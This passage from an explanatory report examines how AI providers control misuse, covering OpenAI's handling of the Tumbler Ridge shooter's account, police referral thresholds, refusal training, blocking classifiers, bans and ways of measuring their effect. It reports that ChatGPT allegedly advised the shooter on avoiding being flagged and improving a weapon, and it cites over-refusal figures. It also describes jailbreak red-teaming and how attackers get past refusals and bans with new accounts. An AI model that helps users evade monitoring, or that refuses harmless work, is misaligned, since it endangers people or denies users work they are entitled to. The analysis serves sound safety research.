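About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to alert the authorities, and the company's leaders decided against it, according to the Journal's account in Fortune (2026). OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the attack, as the force confirmed in MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026). Provincial officials also complain, as reported by Seek Your Sounds, that OpenAI did not mention the shooter's account when it met them the day after the shooting, at a meeting arranged beforehand. The company asked them for an RCMP contact a day later, according to the same report.

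After the ban, Van Rootselaar used ChatGPT through a second account. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who return, but it discovered this account only when her name became public. Its staff had considered reporting her to the police, yet once the company closed her first account, it no longer knew what she was doing on ChatGPT.

It isn't clear that a call to the police in June 2025 would have prevented the attack. The attack came eight months later, and The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* reports that the police already knew Van Rootselaar through a history of mental health contacts. But that history also weakens the case for OpenAI's decision not to call, because nobody could consider the chats together with what the police knew about her mental health.

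### What changed afterwards

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria some months before the letter. Reviewers no longer needed to see a target, a means and a time for the violence in the conversation, and mental health and behavioural experts helped with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the June account. The letter does not explain why the company evidently did not apply them to that account before the attack. Osman (2026) reports in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that in March, Solomon asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year for possible referral to the RCMP.

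OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the thresholds in its automated systems. Solomon first responded that he had not yet seen a detailed plan, as quoted in BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. By April, Canada's AI safety institute had gained access to OpenAI's protocols and was writing a report on them, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town the same month. The province's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW's report.

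In September British Columbia sued OpenAI in California over its failure to warn the police. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI never delivered the safety reforms it had promised. The province also asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). Several victims and families have brought their own cases.

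Later reporting has shifted some attention away from the missing referral and towards the chatbot's answers. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026) summarises two articles in the magazine Mother Jones. According to these, ChatGPT described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom, advised Van Rootselaar on how to avoid being flagged, and suggested improvements to an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer. If the reports are accurate, other controls failed besides referral.

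Outsiders still know little about how OpenAI handled the account. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered the company to produce documents about its policies and Van Rootselaar's interactions with its products. OpenAI has asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The future of the province's own lawsuit depends partly on its new government. In November, the departing attorney general, Niki Sharma, called on the incoming premier to continue it.

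### When to tell the police

OpenAI set a high threshold for referrals because they can also hurt people. A police visit can be distressing, and most people who describe violence to a chatbot are writing fiction, venting or frightened by their own thoughts. Some of them may be less likely to seek help if they expect to be reported. OpenAI's 2025 self-harm policy reflected this worry. CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* explains that the company directed suicidal users to helplines and, out of respect for their privacy, did not automatically refer them to the police.

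A legal duty to report could make the problem worse. If the law punishes a company for missed cases but not for needless referrals, the company will send the police almost everything. After the shooting, Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, opposed such a duty and called instead for greater openness from AI companies in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026).

One argument for referral to the police is that it takes less privacy from a user whose conversation the provider's staff have already read. The police can also check things that the provider's reviewers can't, such as whether officers have visited the address before. And if the provider bans the account without telling anyone, it stops monitoring the user and nobody else knows to start. CIPPIC, a technology law clinic also at the University of Ottawa, similarly criticises proposals to restrict access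 to chatbots for not specifying what a company must do when it detects alarming behaviour.

Setting the threshold for referrals by how bad each kind of error is shows why reasonable people disagree so strongly. If missing an attack is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary police visit, a provider should refer anyone whose chance of carrying one out exceeds about 0.1%. Of 1,000 people at that level, 999 would have hurt nobody. People will accept that ratio if they think of a referral as a quiet check of police records, but not if they imagine armed officers at the home of a person in a mental health crisis.

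Requiring imminence is hard to defend in either case. A provider may see a person's thoughts months before they settle on a date, when there is more time to intervene, and a rule that requires a date excludes those cases. A better rule would allow earlier referrals but send the uncertain ones to people who can assess them without going to the person's home. Solomon and Altman reportedly discussed a similar arrangement, in which Canadian experts would judge whether flagged conversations warranted a call to the police. Eby wanted a national threshold for reporting, which would at least take the decision away from each company's managers.

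Police requests for data can't make up for cases a company doesn't report, because the police have to suspect someone first. OpenAI received only 10 emergency requests from authorities in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one. It received 28 in the first half of 2026.

OpenAI's own referrals are now more frequent than that. On 30 October, the company said it had made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026, or just over two a day. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown. Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) adds that it gave no earlier figure for comparison, so the number can't show how far the threshold has moved since Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI plans to publish regular reports from early 2027. To judge the new threshold, readers would need to know how many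 referrals the police thought worth pursuing and how many led officers to visit someone who posed no danger.

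## Dividing the work with refusal training

Providers now use refusal training mainly when the harm is visible in the request or the answer, as with bomb-making instructions. They rely on controls outside the model when the harm depends on who the user is, how much text the user produces or what the user does with it. ChatGPT had no grounds to refuse the Russian front organisation's requests for translations and monthly reports, and investigators had to work out what the accounts were doing. In 2020 providers relied almost entirely on outside controls. By 2023 the models themselves refused many requests, and since 2025 providers have moved some of that work back outside the model, to classifiers they run.

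### Comparing the controls

The speeds in the table are rough estimates.

| Control | What it works from | When it acts | How fast the provider can change it | Who bears its errors | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The conversation | While the model writes | Weeks or months, for new training and tests | Users of every product on the model | The model answers a harmful request that looks harmless |
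| Usage policy | A written rule | Before use | Days to write, often weeks of notice | Honest customers who avoid harmless uses | Dishonest customers ignore it |
| Application review | The developer's description and demonstration | Before launch | From the next application | Developers who wait or get a refusal | The product changes after approval |
| Moderation classifier | One text or exchange | Before or after the answer | Minutes for a threshold, weeks for a new category | People who write about sensitive subjects | The harm isn't visible in the text |
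| Monitoring | Traffic, payments and connections over time | Hours to months later | At once, if an investigator has a lead | People whose private texts staff read | The misuse is spread over many accounts |
| Ban | Evidence from the other controls | After a violation | At once | Everyone who relies on the account | The user opens another account |

A model trained to refuse can use the whole conversation, answer part of a request and explain what it left out, whereas a moderation classifier only produces a score. But the model normally has no access to the customer's payment records or to similar requests from other accounts.

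Mistakes in refusal training also affect the most uses. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) notes that a safer model leaves less work for monitoring and classifiers, but that changing the model can affect all of its uses, including those where the refused text would be acceptable. A developer whose filter blocks too many thrillers can raise the filter's threshold for violence. If the model itself refuses to write them, the developer can only reword the instructions or switch to a different model.

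Refusal training is the only one of these technical controls that stays with a model when someone downloads it. But it changes what the model tends to write and leaves much of its underlying ability in place, so people can sometimes get around the refusals, whether the model runs on a provider's servers or their own.

### InstructGPT and the problem of context

While OpenAI sold only the base GPT-3, it had to rely on controls outside the model to deal with every harmful request. InstructGPT could have refused some of these requests itself, since Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their method could also train a model to refuse. Computing power was no great obstacle. Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3 (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that performs a thousand trillion operations a second).

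Deciding what to refuse was the harder problem. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked their labelers to mark outputs as "potentially harmful". They dropped this because labelers had to guess too much about how people would use the text, and could not see which product a prompt was meant for. They asked narrower questions instead, such as whether an output contained violence or denigrated a protected group. In the final evaluation they told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, although the training had put helpfulness first.

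Ouyang and colleagues gave the models sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection, and used Perspective to score the continuations for toxicity. People also rated continuations of 1,729 of these openings. Because training had made InstructGPT better at following instructions, it was less toxic than GPT-3 when told to be respectful and much more toxic when told to be toxic. This reduced the risk from careless developers, who could now expect an instruction to be polite to work, but it gave malicious users a better tool. Controls outside the model therefore had to deal with fewer accidents but more capable misuse.

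### How GPT-4 learned when to refuse

By the time OpenAI trained GPT-4, it had written policies, a classifier based on them and two years of customers' prompts. It combined all three in a method called rule-based reward models, which worked as follows:

1. OpenAI collected prompts, mostly from its own traffic with users' consent. The Moderation endpoint, GPT-4 and human reviewers sorted them into content categories.
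2. For each category, staff wrote a rubric, a set of multiple-choice questions about an answer.
3. During reinforcement learning, the model in training answered a prompt, and a second GPT-4 model used the rubric to classify the answer. It might be a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, disallowed content or a safe answer.
4. OpenAI rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, in addition to the usual reward based on human rankings.

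Ouyang and colleagues' labelers had to guess what might be harmful. Rubrics partly solved this problem, because GPT-4's grader only had to match each answer to a description. OpenAI's staff still had to make the difficult judgements when they wrote the rubrics.

OpenAI had to reward GPT-4 for answering harmless requests because early versions refused too much. One declined to say where to find cheap cigarettes and lectured the user on smoking. To teach GPT-4 a finer distinction, OpenAI had its models rewrite prohibited prompts into close variants that asked for nothing prohibited, then used the rubrics to check that GPT-4 answered them. More than 50 outside experts also probed the model, and OpenAI used their findings to collect more training data, for example on requests to synthesise dangerous chemicals.

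According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content, and followed OpenAI's policy 29% more often on sensitive subjects such as medical advice. GPT-4 produced toxic output 0.73% of the time on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

The 82% is a relative reduction, so if GPT-3.5 had answered 50 of 100 prohibited requests, GPT-4 would have answered 9, but if GPT-3.5 had answered 10, GPT-4 would have answered about 2. OpenAI also chose the prompts itself. The results support its claim that refusal training had improved a great deal, but they don't show that the outside controls had become unnecessary. The report recommends keeping those controls because people could still get GPT-4 to produce prohibited content.

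OpenAI looked for failures in its paying customers' traffic. Anthropic had few users, so for its 2022 work on harmlessness training and red-teaming it had to pay people to provoke failures. Red-teaming can find a dangerous failure before any customer does, but people paid to attack a model are unlikely to think of using it to advertise fake medicine, which OpenAI discovered only because customers did it.

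### How the two sides supply each other

OpenAI used its usage policy and moderation classifier in training GPT-4 to refuse requests. The policy provided the categories for GPT-4's rubrics, and the classifier helped to sort the prompts. OpenAI had also used its classifiers and a word list to find the erotic text that it removed from GPT-4's training data. In 2022, Markov and colleagues had already presented their classifier as a way to evaluate and guide models as well as to moderate them.

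When OpenAI began work on InstructGPT, few customers typed plain instructions, because GPT-3 didn't follow them well. Labelers therefore based some of the training prompts they wrote on the uses people had described in their waitlist applications for access.

Monitoring can uncover new cases of misuse, such as a spam campaign, that become examples for the next classifier or the next round of training. In 2023, OpenAI said one reason it offered its most capable models through its own services and an API was that it could see how people misused them in practice and design countermeasures.

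The model can also help improve the controls. OpenAI gave GPT-4 a draft policy and had it classify a set of test texts. When GPT-4 got one wrong, staff checked whether the policy was ambiguous. GPT-4 also labelled examples for people to review, which let OpenAI build a classifier for a new subject faster.

This sharing saves work, but it can copy an error from one control to the next. Suppose the classifier wrongly scores a support group's messages as hate. If the provider filters training data with it, the model learns less about how such groups write, and if the provider sorts prompts with it, the model may learn to refuse their questions. OpenAI acknowledged in 2022 that filtering can introduce harmful biases. Sharing a classifier also weakens some tests. OpenAI measured GPT-4's progress partly by counting how often the Moderation endpoint flagged its answers, but the endpoint had helped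 to choose the training prompts, so the training and the test could have missed the same kinds of harm.

### A toy model of refusals and bans

A calculation shows why a provider might want both refusals and bans, even if each is unreliable. Suppose a malicious user needs 10 useful answers to complete a project. The model answers each request with probability $a = 0.1$. Each request also leads to a ban with probability $b = 0.05$, independently of whether the model answers, and the user doesn't receive an answer to a request that triggers a ban.

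A request therefore produces a useful answer with probability $a(1-b) = 0.095$ and a ban with probability 0.05. Otherwise nothing happens and the user tries again. The chance that a useful answer comes before a ban is 0.095 out of 0.145, or about 66%, and the user has to win this race $n$ times in a row:

$$P = \left(\frac{a(1-b)}{a(1-b)+b}\right)^{n}$$

The table gives the chance of finishing with a single account.

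| Controls | One answer needed | Ten answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals only ($a = 0.1$, $b = 0$) | 100%, after about 10 requests | 100%, after about 100 requests |
| Bans only ($a = 1$, $b = 0.05$) | 95% | 60% |
| Both ($a = 0.1$, $b = 0.05$) | 66% | 1.5% |

Refusals alone only delay a patient user. With only bans, the user still has a 60% chance of finishing, because the monitoring system has just ten requests in which to detect the misuse. Combining the two works much better, since refusals force the user to send many more requests and each one is another chance of a ban. On average the ban comes at the 20th request, when the user has collected about two useful answers.

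The combination gives little protection when one answer is enough to cause harm. In that case the provider needs either a model that refuses almost every time or a filter that stops the answer before the user can read it.

The 1.5% also assumes that a banned user gives up. Someone who can open new accounts and keep the answers they already have will always finish eventually, and will lose an average of

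$$\frac{nb}{a(1-b)} = \frac{10 \times 0.05}{0.095} \approx 5.3$$

accounts on the way. If each ban wiped out the user's progress, they would need about 69 accounts, but a ban doesn't delete text that someone has saved. The protection therefore depends heavily on how hard it is to open another account. Five accounts may discourage a teenager, but they mean nothing to an organisation that runs 5,000.

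The independence assumption matters too, but how much depends on the kind of correlation. If bans fall only on requests that the model refuses, because the same suspicious words trigger both, the chance of finishing rises only from 1.5% to 1.7%. The result is much worse if the correlation is between users. Suppose one user in ten has found a style of request that the model answers 90% of the time and the monitoring system never notices. The average answer and ban rates across all users can still be 0.1 and 0.05 if the other nine get answers to about 1% of their requests and bans on nearly 6%. The user with the successful style will always finish and the others almost never will, so 10% of users succeed instead of 1.5%.

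A provider that tested refusals and monitoring separately and looked only at averages would miss this difference. A model and a monitoring system trained on the same labels are more likely to share such a weakness, which is a reason to base some monitoring on payments, connections and other evidence unrelated to the text.

### Dual-use requests

Many requests are dual-use, meaning the answer serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. A chemist and a poisoner may ask the same question about a toxin. If refusal training teaches the model only to comply or refuse, the provider must choose between helping the poisoner and turning away the chemist.

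Providers make that choice very differently. Nous Research, which sells models that seldom refuse, wrote 166 prompts in 32 categories of request that leading models typically turn down. Its *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) scored each model by how often it answered, except in three categories, including suicide, where refusing counted as correct. The scores were 11 for GPT-5, 15 for Claude Opus 4.1, 24 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 51 for Grok 4. Nous's own Hermes 4 scored highest, at 57 in its reasoning mode. Nous had a strong incentive to design a test that favored its own model, but less incentive to distort the gap between GPT-5 and Grok 4.

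OpenAI's two open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, scored 6 and 5, so they refused even more than GPT-5. This may be deliberate, because OpenAI can't monitor or ban people who run its open models on their own computers. Or these smaller models may be worse at recognising which requests are harmless.

Refusals can hinder people who are trying to prevent misuse. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested three Claude models at screening biological sequences for hazards and recorded how often each refused the task.

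| Model | Declined to assess toxins | Declined to assess harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Sonnet 5 refused more than a third of the harmless sequences, which would make it nearly useless to a laboratory screening its orders. Opus 4.8 was much better at distinguishing harmless sequences from toxins. Haiku 4.5 assessed every sequence but let all the toxins through, so a low refusal rate is not enough. *BioFirewall* also warns against counting a refusal as a correct detection, because a model can refuse a sequence without having identified it as dangerous.

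### From refusals to partial answers

OpenAI changed its approach to dual-use requests with GPT-5 in August 2025. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that refusal training depends too much on what the user seems to intend. They asked o3, an earlier OpenAI model, for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge in two different wordings. o3 fully answered one and flatly refused the other. GPT-5 withheld the details even when given the wording o3 had answered, and offered to help with safety standards and a checklist for suppliers.

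The new method, safe-completion training, judges the model's answer instead of sorting requests into safe and unsafe. The model first learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. In the reinforcement learning that follows, one reward model gives each answer a safety score $s$ and another gives it a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

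$$r = h \cdot s$$

An informative refusal can count as helpful if it offers the user something else of value. The scores in this table are hypothetical.

| Answer to a dual-use request | $h$ | $s$ | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General overview with safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Overview with one detail slightly beyond the policy | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

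The formula rewards the model for finding something useful that it can safely say. But as the last row shows, it can also reward a small violation that makes the answer much more helpful. Yuan and colleagues describe the method as maximising helpfulness within the policy's limits, but whether those limits hold in practice depends on how steeply the safety score falls for minor violations.

OpenAI rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour to match. The test is now whether the answer would make the harmful act materially easier, rather than whether the user wants advice or instructions for wrongdoing. For example, a user can now get a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not a procedure. Intent still matters, but only when the user states it. If someone says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse them even information that it would give anyone else.

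To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, and also compared o3 with GPT-5. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four answers to each. The version trained on safe completions was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the others. It was more helpful, and its remaining mistakes were less severe. The comparison between the matched versions is stronger evidence than the one between o3 and GPT-5, which differ in many other ways.

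The helpfulness result warrants some caution because the researchers scored only safe answers for helpfulness. If only one version gave unsafe answers to the hardest prompts, its average excluded those prompts while the other's included them.

Partial answers also leave some work for monitoring. A person might ask for twenty harmless overviews and piece together something more dangerous, and only a record of the whole series would show this. A user who gets general answers is also harder to spot than one who is repeatedly refused, because the record looks much like a student's.

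### Classifiers that the provider runs

For the most dangerous subjects, providers have added classifiers that can stop an answer regardless of what the model or the developer does. The Moderation endpoint, by contrast, left developers to decide whether to stop an answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the system Anthropic built to protect against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

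The system begins with a constitution, a written list of what is and isn't allowed. In the chemical weapons version, explaining high-school chemistry is allowed and purifying restricted chemicals is not. A model that Anthropic has trained to be helpful but not harmless writes examples of both allowed and disallowed requests and answers. Software then translates and paraphrases these examples and adds known attacks. Anthropic trains one classifier on the inputs and another on the outputs. When a new threat appears, staff can change the list and generate new examples, which is faster than waiting for real cases and having people label them.

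The output classifier has to work while the answer is still appearing on the user's screen. After each token, it estimates the probability that the full answer will turn out to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate exceeds a threshold. For an answer of $T$ tokens, with $y = 1$ if the whole answer is harmful and $y = 0$ if not, training minimises

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{NTP}} + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} L_{\text{BCE}}\left(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\right)$$

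The sum penalises a wrong estimate at every point in the answer, so the classifier learns to recognise a harmful answer from its opening words where it can. The first term, weighted by $\lambda$, is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly and helps keep training stable.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a method that would work on all ten of its test questions. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One apparent success was due to a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had correctly flagged the text.

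The early version also refused far too many harmless requests to be sold as a product. Anthropic built a better one, which raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. In automated tests it blocked more than 95% of attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. However, the long human test was run on the early version, so the evidence that people couldn't break the system doesn't cover the version with the low refusal rate.

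Blocking 95% of attacks would not by itself stop a patient attacker. If each attempt independently had a 4.4% chance of success, someone who needed ten answers would get them after about 227 attempts on average. As in the toy model, the provider also needs to notice the failed attempts and close the account.

Anthropic began using the classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a processor for language models, summarises how the extra computing and mistaken refusals have fallen since. Anthropic put the extra computing at roughly 1% for Opus 4, and over a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5 the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. Biologists and chemists will receive most of these refusals.

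A cascade like the one OpenAI uses for Safety Reasoner can cut the cost by running an expensive classifier only on what a cheap one flags. If the cheap check added 1% to the cost of each request and the expensive one 20%, but only 2% of requests reached the second stage, the average added cost would be 1.4%. But the expensive classifier can't catch anything the cheap one misses. OpenAI also sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in parallel with the answer to avoid delay, so a user may read some of the text before the check finishes.

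Blocking classifiers suit a narrow set of severe harms. Developers can adapt them to a new threat without retraining the main model, and a mistake in a classifier doesn't affect the model's other abilities. They are a poor replacement for refusal training on everyday subjects, where a tactful partial answer is usually better than a response cut off mid-sentence.

### Design or circumstance

OpenAI has presented its mix of controls as deliberate. When it launched the API in 2020, it said that it wanted to be able to withdraw access from harmful applications. In 2022, it wrote that it needed several stages of intervention because each has limits. Sharma and colleagues similarly compare multiple safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes are unlikely to line up.

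The order of events suggests a less deliberate division of the work. OpenAI had regarded GPT-3 as a research artifact, so it had a product to sell before it had a way to make the model refuse. The first big change to the model's behaviour came from InstructGPT, which OpenAI developed for research on long-term alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and not to reduce misuse or please customers. Rule-based reward models then became possible only once a model could apply a written rubric. Yuan and colleagues likewise argue that the old choice between complying and refusing was appropriate for early models such as GPT-4, which could not reason about the finer distinctions in a policy.

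Anthropic's example only partly supports this reading. It shows that a company could work on harmlessness before selling a model, so OpenAI's order was not the only possible one. But Anthropic's order also suited its circumstances, because it had researchers and no customers to monitor.

Developers probably intended to use several controls from the start, but they assigned tasks to each one mostly according to what worked at the time. OpenAI's strict early review of applications looks more like a substitute for refusals and reliable detection than a considered preference for reviewing products, and the company dropped it once it had more customers and trusted its monitoring. Later choices look more deliberate. Anthropic could have applied its blocking classifiers to every rule in its policy, but it concentrated them on weapons that could kill large numbers of people, where even a rare failure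 is serious enough to justify blocking some chemists' legitimate requests.

Detecting spam, fake grassroots campaigns and fraud by resellers has largely remained a job for monitoring since 2020, even though models have become far better at refusing, because single requests seldom reveal such misuse.

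## Measuring whether the controls reduce misuse

A provider can easily count the accounts it bans and the prompts it blocks. To show that its controls reduce misuse, it would also need to estimate how much misuse the controls miss and how much there would have been without them. Providers seldom publish either estimate.

### What the published numbers leave out

Ban totals don't show what share of rule-breaking accounts a company catches, because they don't include how many accounts broke the rules. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Assuming every ban was correct, it caught 95% of the accounts that broke its rules if there were 12 million of them, but 11% if there were 100 million. When Anthropic (2025) first released its counts of bans, appeals and child-safety reports, it called them a starting point.

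Case reports cover only what investigators caught, so a provider with poor detection will have fewer cases to report and may seem to have less misuse.

A classifier's recall on a test set measures how often it catches examples that someone has already collected. If developers used earlier classifiers to find those examples, the test set may lack the kinds of text those classifiers miss. OpenAI acknowledged in 2022 that academic test sets often didn't reflect the misuse it saw in practice, partly because real prompts had a different style. A fixed test set also doesn't capture how spammers change their wording when a filter blocks them.

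Prevented harm is the hardest outcome to measure. If a ban stops someone from sending 5,000 phishing emails, there are no emails to count. A provider could estimate the effect of a control, such as an identity check, by introducing it for a random half of new accounts and comparing the two halves. It would have to audit both halves equally closely, because closer monitoring of one half would reveal more violations there even if the control had reduced them. This experiment is defensible for spam but not for help with biological weapons.

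A rougher method is to compare rates of misuse before and after a change, such as the end of OpenAI's application reviews in late 2022. That comparison would have been hard to interpret because ChatGPT came out soon afterwards and brought in a different group of users.

### Auditing traffic that nothing flagged

The most direct way to estimate what a filter misses is to have people read a random sample of the conversations it let through. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 of these and find no violations. The true rate could still be above zero, because a small sample can miss rare events. The 95% upper bound is the rate $p$ at which a clean audit would happen only 5% of the time:

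$$(1-p)^{10{,}000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.0003$$

The provider can therefore be fairly confident that it misses violations in no more than about 0.03% of unflagged conversations. In ten million unflagged conversations, that is still up to about 3,000 with violations. In general, an audit of $n$ conversations that finds no violations gives an upper bound of about $3/n$ on the share that contain them.

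The audit is more informative when combined with the number of correct flags. If reviewers also confirmed 3,600 violations among the flagged conversations from the same period, the filter caught 3,600 of at most 6,600 violations, a recall of at least about 55%. Its recall might be much higher, but the audit can't establish that. To establish a recall of at least 90%, the provider would have to show that the filter missed no more than 400 violations. That would take an audit of about 75,000 conversations that found no violations, or 6,250 hours of reading at five minutes per conversation. A filter with a recall of exactly 90% would probably fail this test, because reviewers would expect to find about three violations.

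Reviewers can find more violations for the same effort by reading extra conversations that scored just below the threshold, then weighting the results to represent all the traffic. This gives a better estimate of violations just below the threshold, but a worse upper bound on violations that score close to zero. If half of the 10,000 conversations come from the small group near the threshold, only 5,000 are left to represent everything else, and the upper bound for that traffic doubles to 0.06%.

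An audit also misses violations that its reviewers can't recognize. A reviewer who sees a single comment about a road bypass, written in the voice of an invented resident, has no reason to mark it as a violation. To measure how many influence operations it misses, a provider has to sample accounts, or groups of linked accounts, and review weeks of their activity, which involves reading a lot of private text from people who have done nothing suspicious. A model could do the first reading to protect their privacy, but if it is similar to the classifier, it may miss the same violations.

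### Test accounts, delays and returns

A provider can estimate what share of misuse it detects by planting some itself, because it then knows how many cases there were to find. Its testers open accounts without telling the investigators, and run a fake spam operation or ask for phishing emails in the style of earlier cases. If monitoring catches 40 of 50 such accounts, its detection rate for this kind of behaviour is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 66% to 90%. The result applies only to misuse that the testers thought of and imitated well. A tester who has never run a scam may make mistakes that an experienced scammer would avoid.

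Test accounts also show how long detection takes. For real accounts, investigators can measure the time from the first recorded violation to the ban, if the provider has kept the records. This measure leaves out accounts that nobody catches, because they have no ban date. If a provider bans 10 scammers within a day and never notices another 90, its average time to a ban is less than a day. The provider should report the share of test accounts banned within a day, a week and a month, and count those still open as failures.

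The number of useful answers a person gets before being banned is often more relevant than the number of days before the ban. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes criminals who used a stolen AI API key for roughly three weeks to attack further organisations. Three weeks is a long time when software can break into a company in hours, but it would matter less if someone sent only a few questions a week.

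To measure how many people return after a ban, a provider can look for new accounts that share payment details, devices or habits with banned ones. This misses anyone who changes all three. Testers can also help estimate how many people are missed by trying to return after their own bans. If the provider recognises half of the testers who return, and detects 20% of banned users returning, the true figure is probably nearer 40%, or higher if real offenders are better than the testers at hiding.

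### Working back from harm outside the platform

Investigators can also start with scam victims, fake news sites or malicious code and try to find out which model was used. Those outside the company may find evidence in an operator's leaked files or in a prompt accidentally left in a published article. The provider can then check whether it had already banned the account.

Two independent lists of operations even allow an estimate of how many are on neither list. Suppose that a provider has banned 60 influence operations, that outside researchers have found 40 that used its model, and that 10 appear on both lists. The provider caught a quarter of those that the researchers found. If it caught the same share of all operations, the total is

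$$\frac{60 \times 40}{10} = 240$$

Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate animal populations, can estimate how many misuse operations exist from the overlap between those the provider found and those outsiders found. It only works if being on one list doesn't affect the chance of being on the other. Careless operators are easier for everyone to find, which increases the overlap and makes the provider's detection rate look higher than it is. Tips cause the same problem, so an operation should count as the provider's own discovery only if the provider acted before anyone told it about the operation.

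This approach works best for misuse that leaves public traces, such as a propaganda site, which has to attract readers. A stalker who asks for help finding someone's address may leave no evidence that a model was involved.

### Turning a red team's effort into an estimate of risk

It would be unacceptable to evaluate controls on rare and catastrophic harms by waiting to count the victims. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) instead measure how much work a set of controls adds for an attacker, and estimate how many attackers would give up. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk from a system stays below a stated level. Their example involves a hypothetical developer and an attacker with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

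The evaluation has four steps:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent what the novice would need to know.
2. A red team tries to get the answers, using any wording and in any order. Each answer gets a score from 0, for useless, to 1, for as helpful as the model would be without safeguards. This shows how many requests each member fulfils for a given amount of effort.
3. The developer doesn't ban these testers, because they would then spend less time looking for jailbreaks. It tells them when they would have lost an account and adds a time penalty. A separate red team sets the penalty by trying to get past the identity checks for new accounts, and experts allow for illegal methods that the testers can't use.
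4. The developer puts the resulting delay into a model of risk.

The model multiplies the expected number of attempts ($a$), the average damage from a success ($D$) and the chance that an attempt succeeds:

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\, f_T(t)\, dt$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance of success for someone who spends time $t$ on an attempt, and $f_T(t)$ describes how long people are willing to spend. The controls delay success. If an attacker makes $Q$ requests a day to an unprotected model and needs $r$ answers, the work takes $r/Q$ days. Evading the controls adds $E(r)$ days before the attacker reaches the same chance of success:

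$$p_{\text{post}}\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

In a simplified, hypothetical example, suppose 100 people a year make an attempt, and each has a 5% chance of success if they persist long enough and no chance otherwise.

| Situation | Days needed | People who persist that long | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected model | 30 | 20% | 1.0 |
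| Model with controls | 90 | 4% | 0.2 |
| No model | 150 | 2% | 0.1 |

The controls cut the model's addition to the existing risk from 0.9 successes a year to 0.1. But if 10% of people rather than 4% would persist for 90 days, the model would add 0.4 even with the controls. A red team can measure the 60 days of delay but not how many attackers would persist through it. Clymer and colleagues rely on surveys of experts for that estimate, and those experts have few real cases to learn from.

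Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model and admit that "some of [them] are false", though they think developers can make all of them err on the side of caution. The assumptions are that:

- nobody succeeds in less than two weeks;
- the number of attempts each year is fixed and they are spread evenly over time;
- attempts are independent of each other;
- the AI affects risk only through the time an attempt takes;
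- attackers send a protected model the same requests, in the same order, as they would send an unprotected one;
- attackers aim for a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more.

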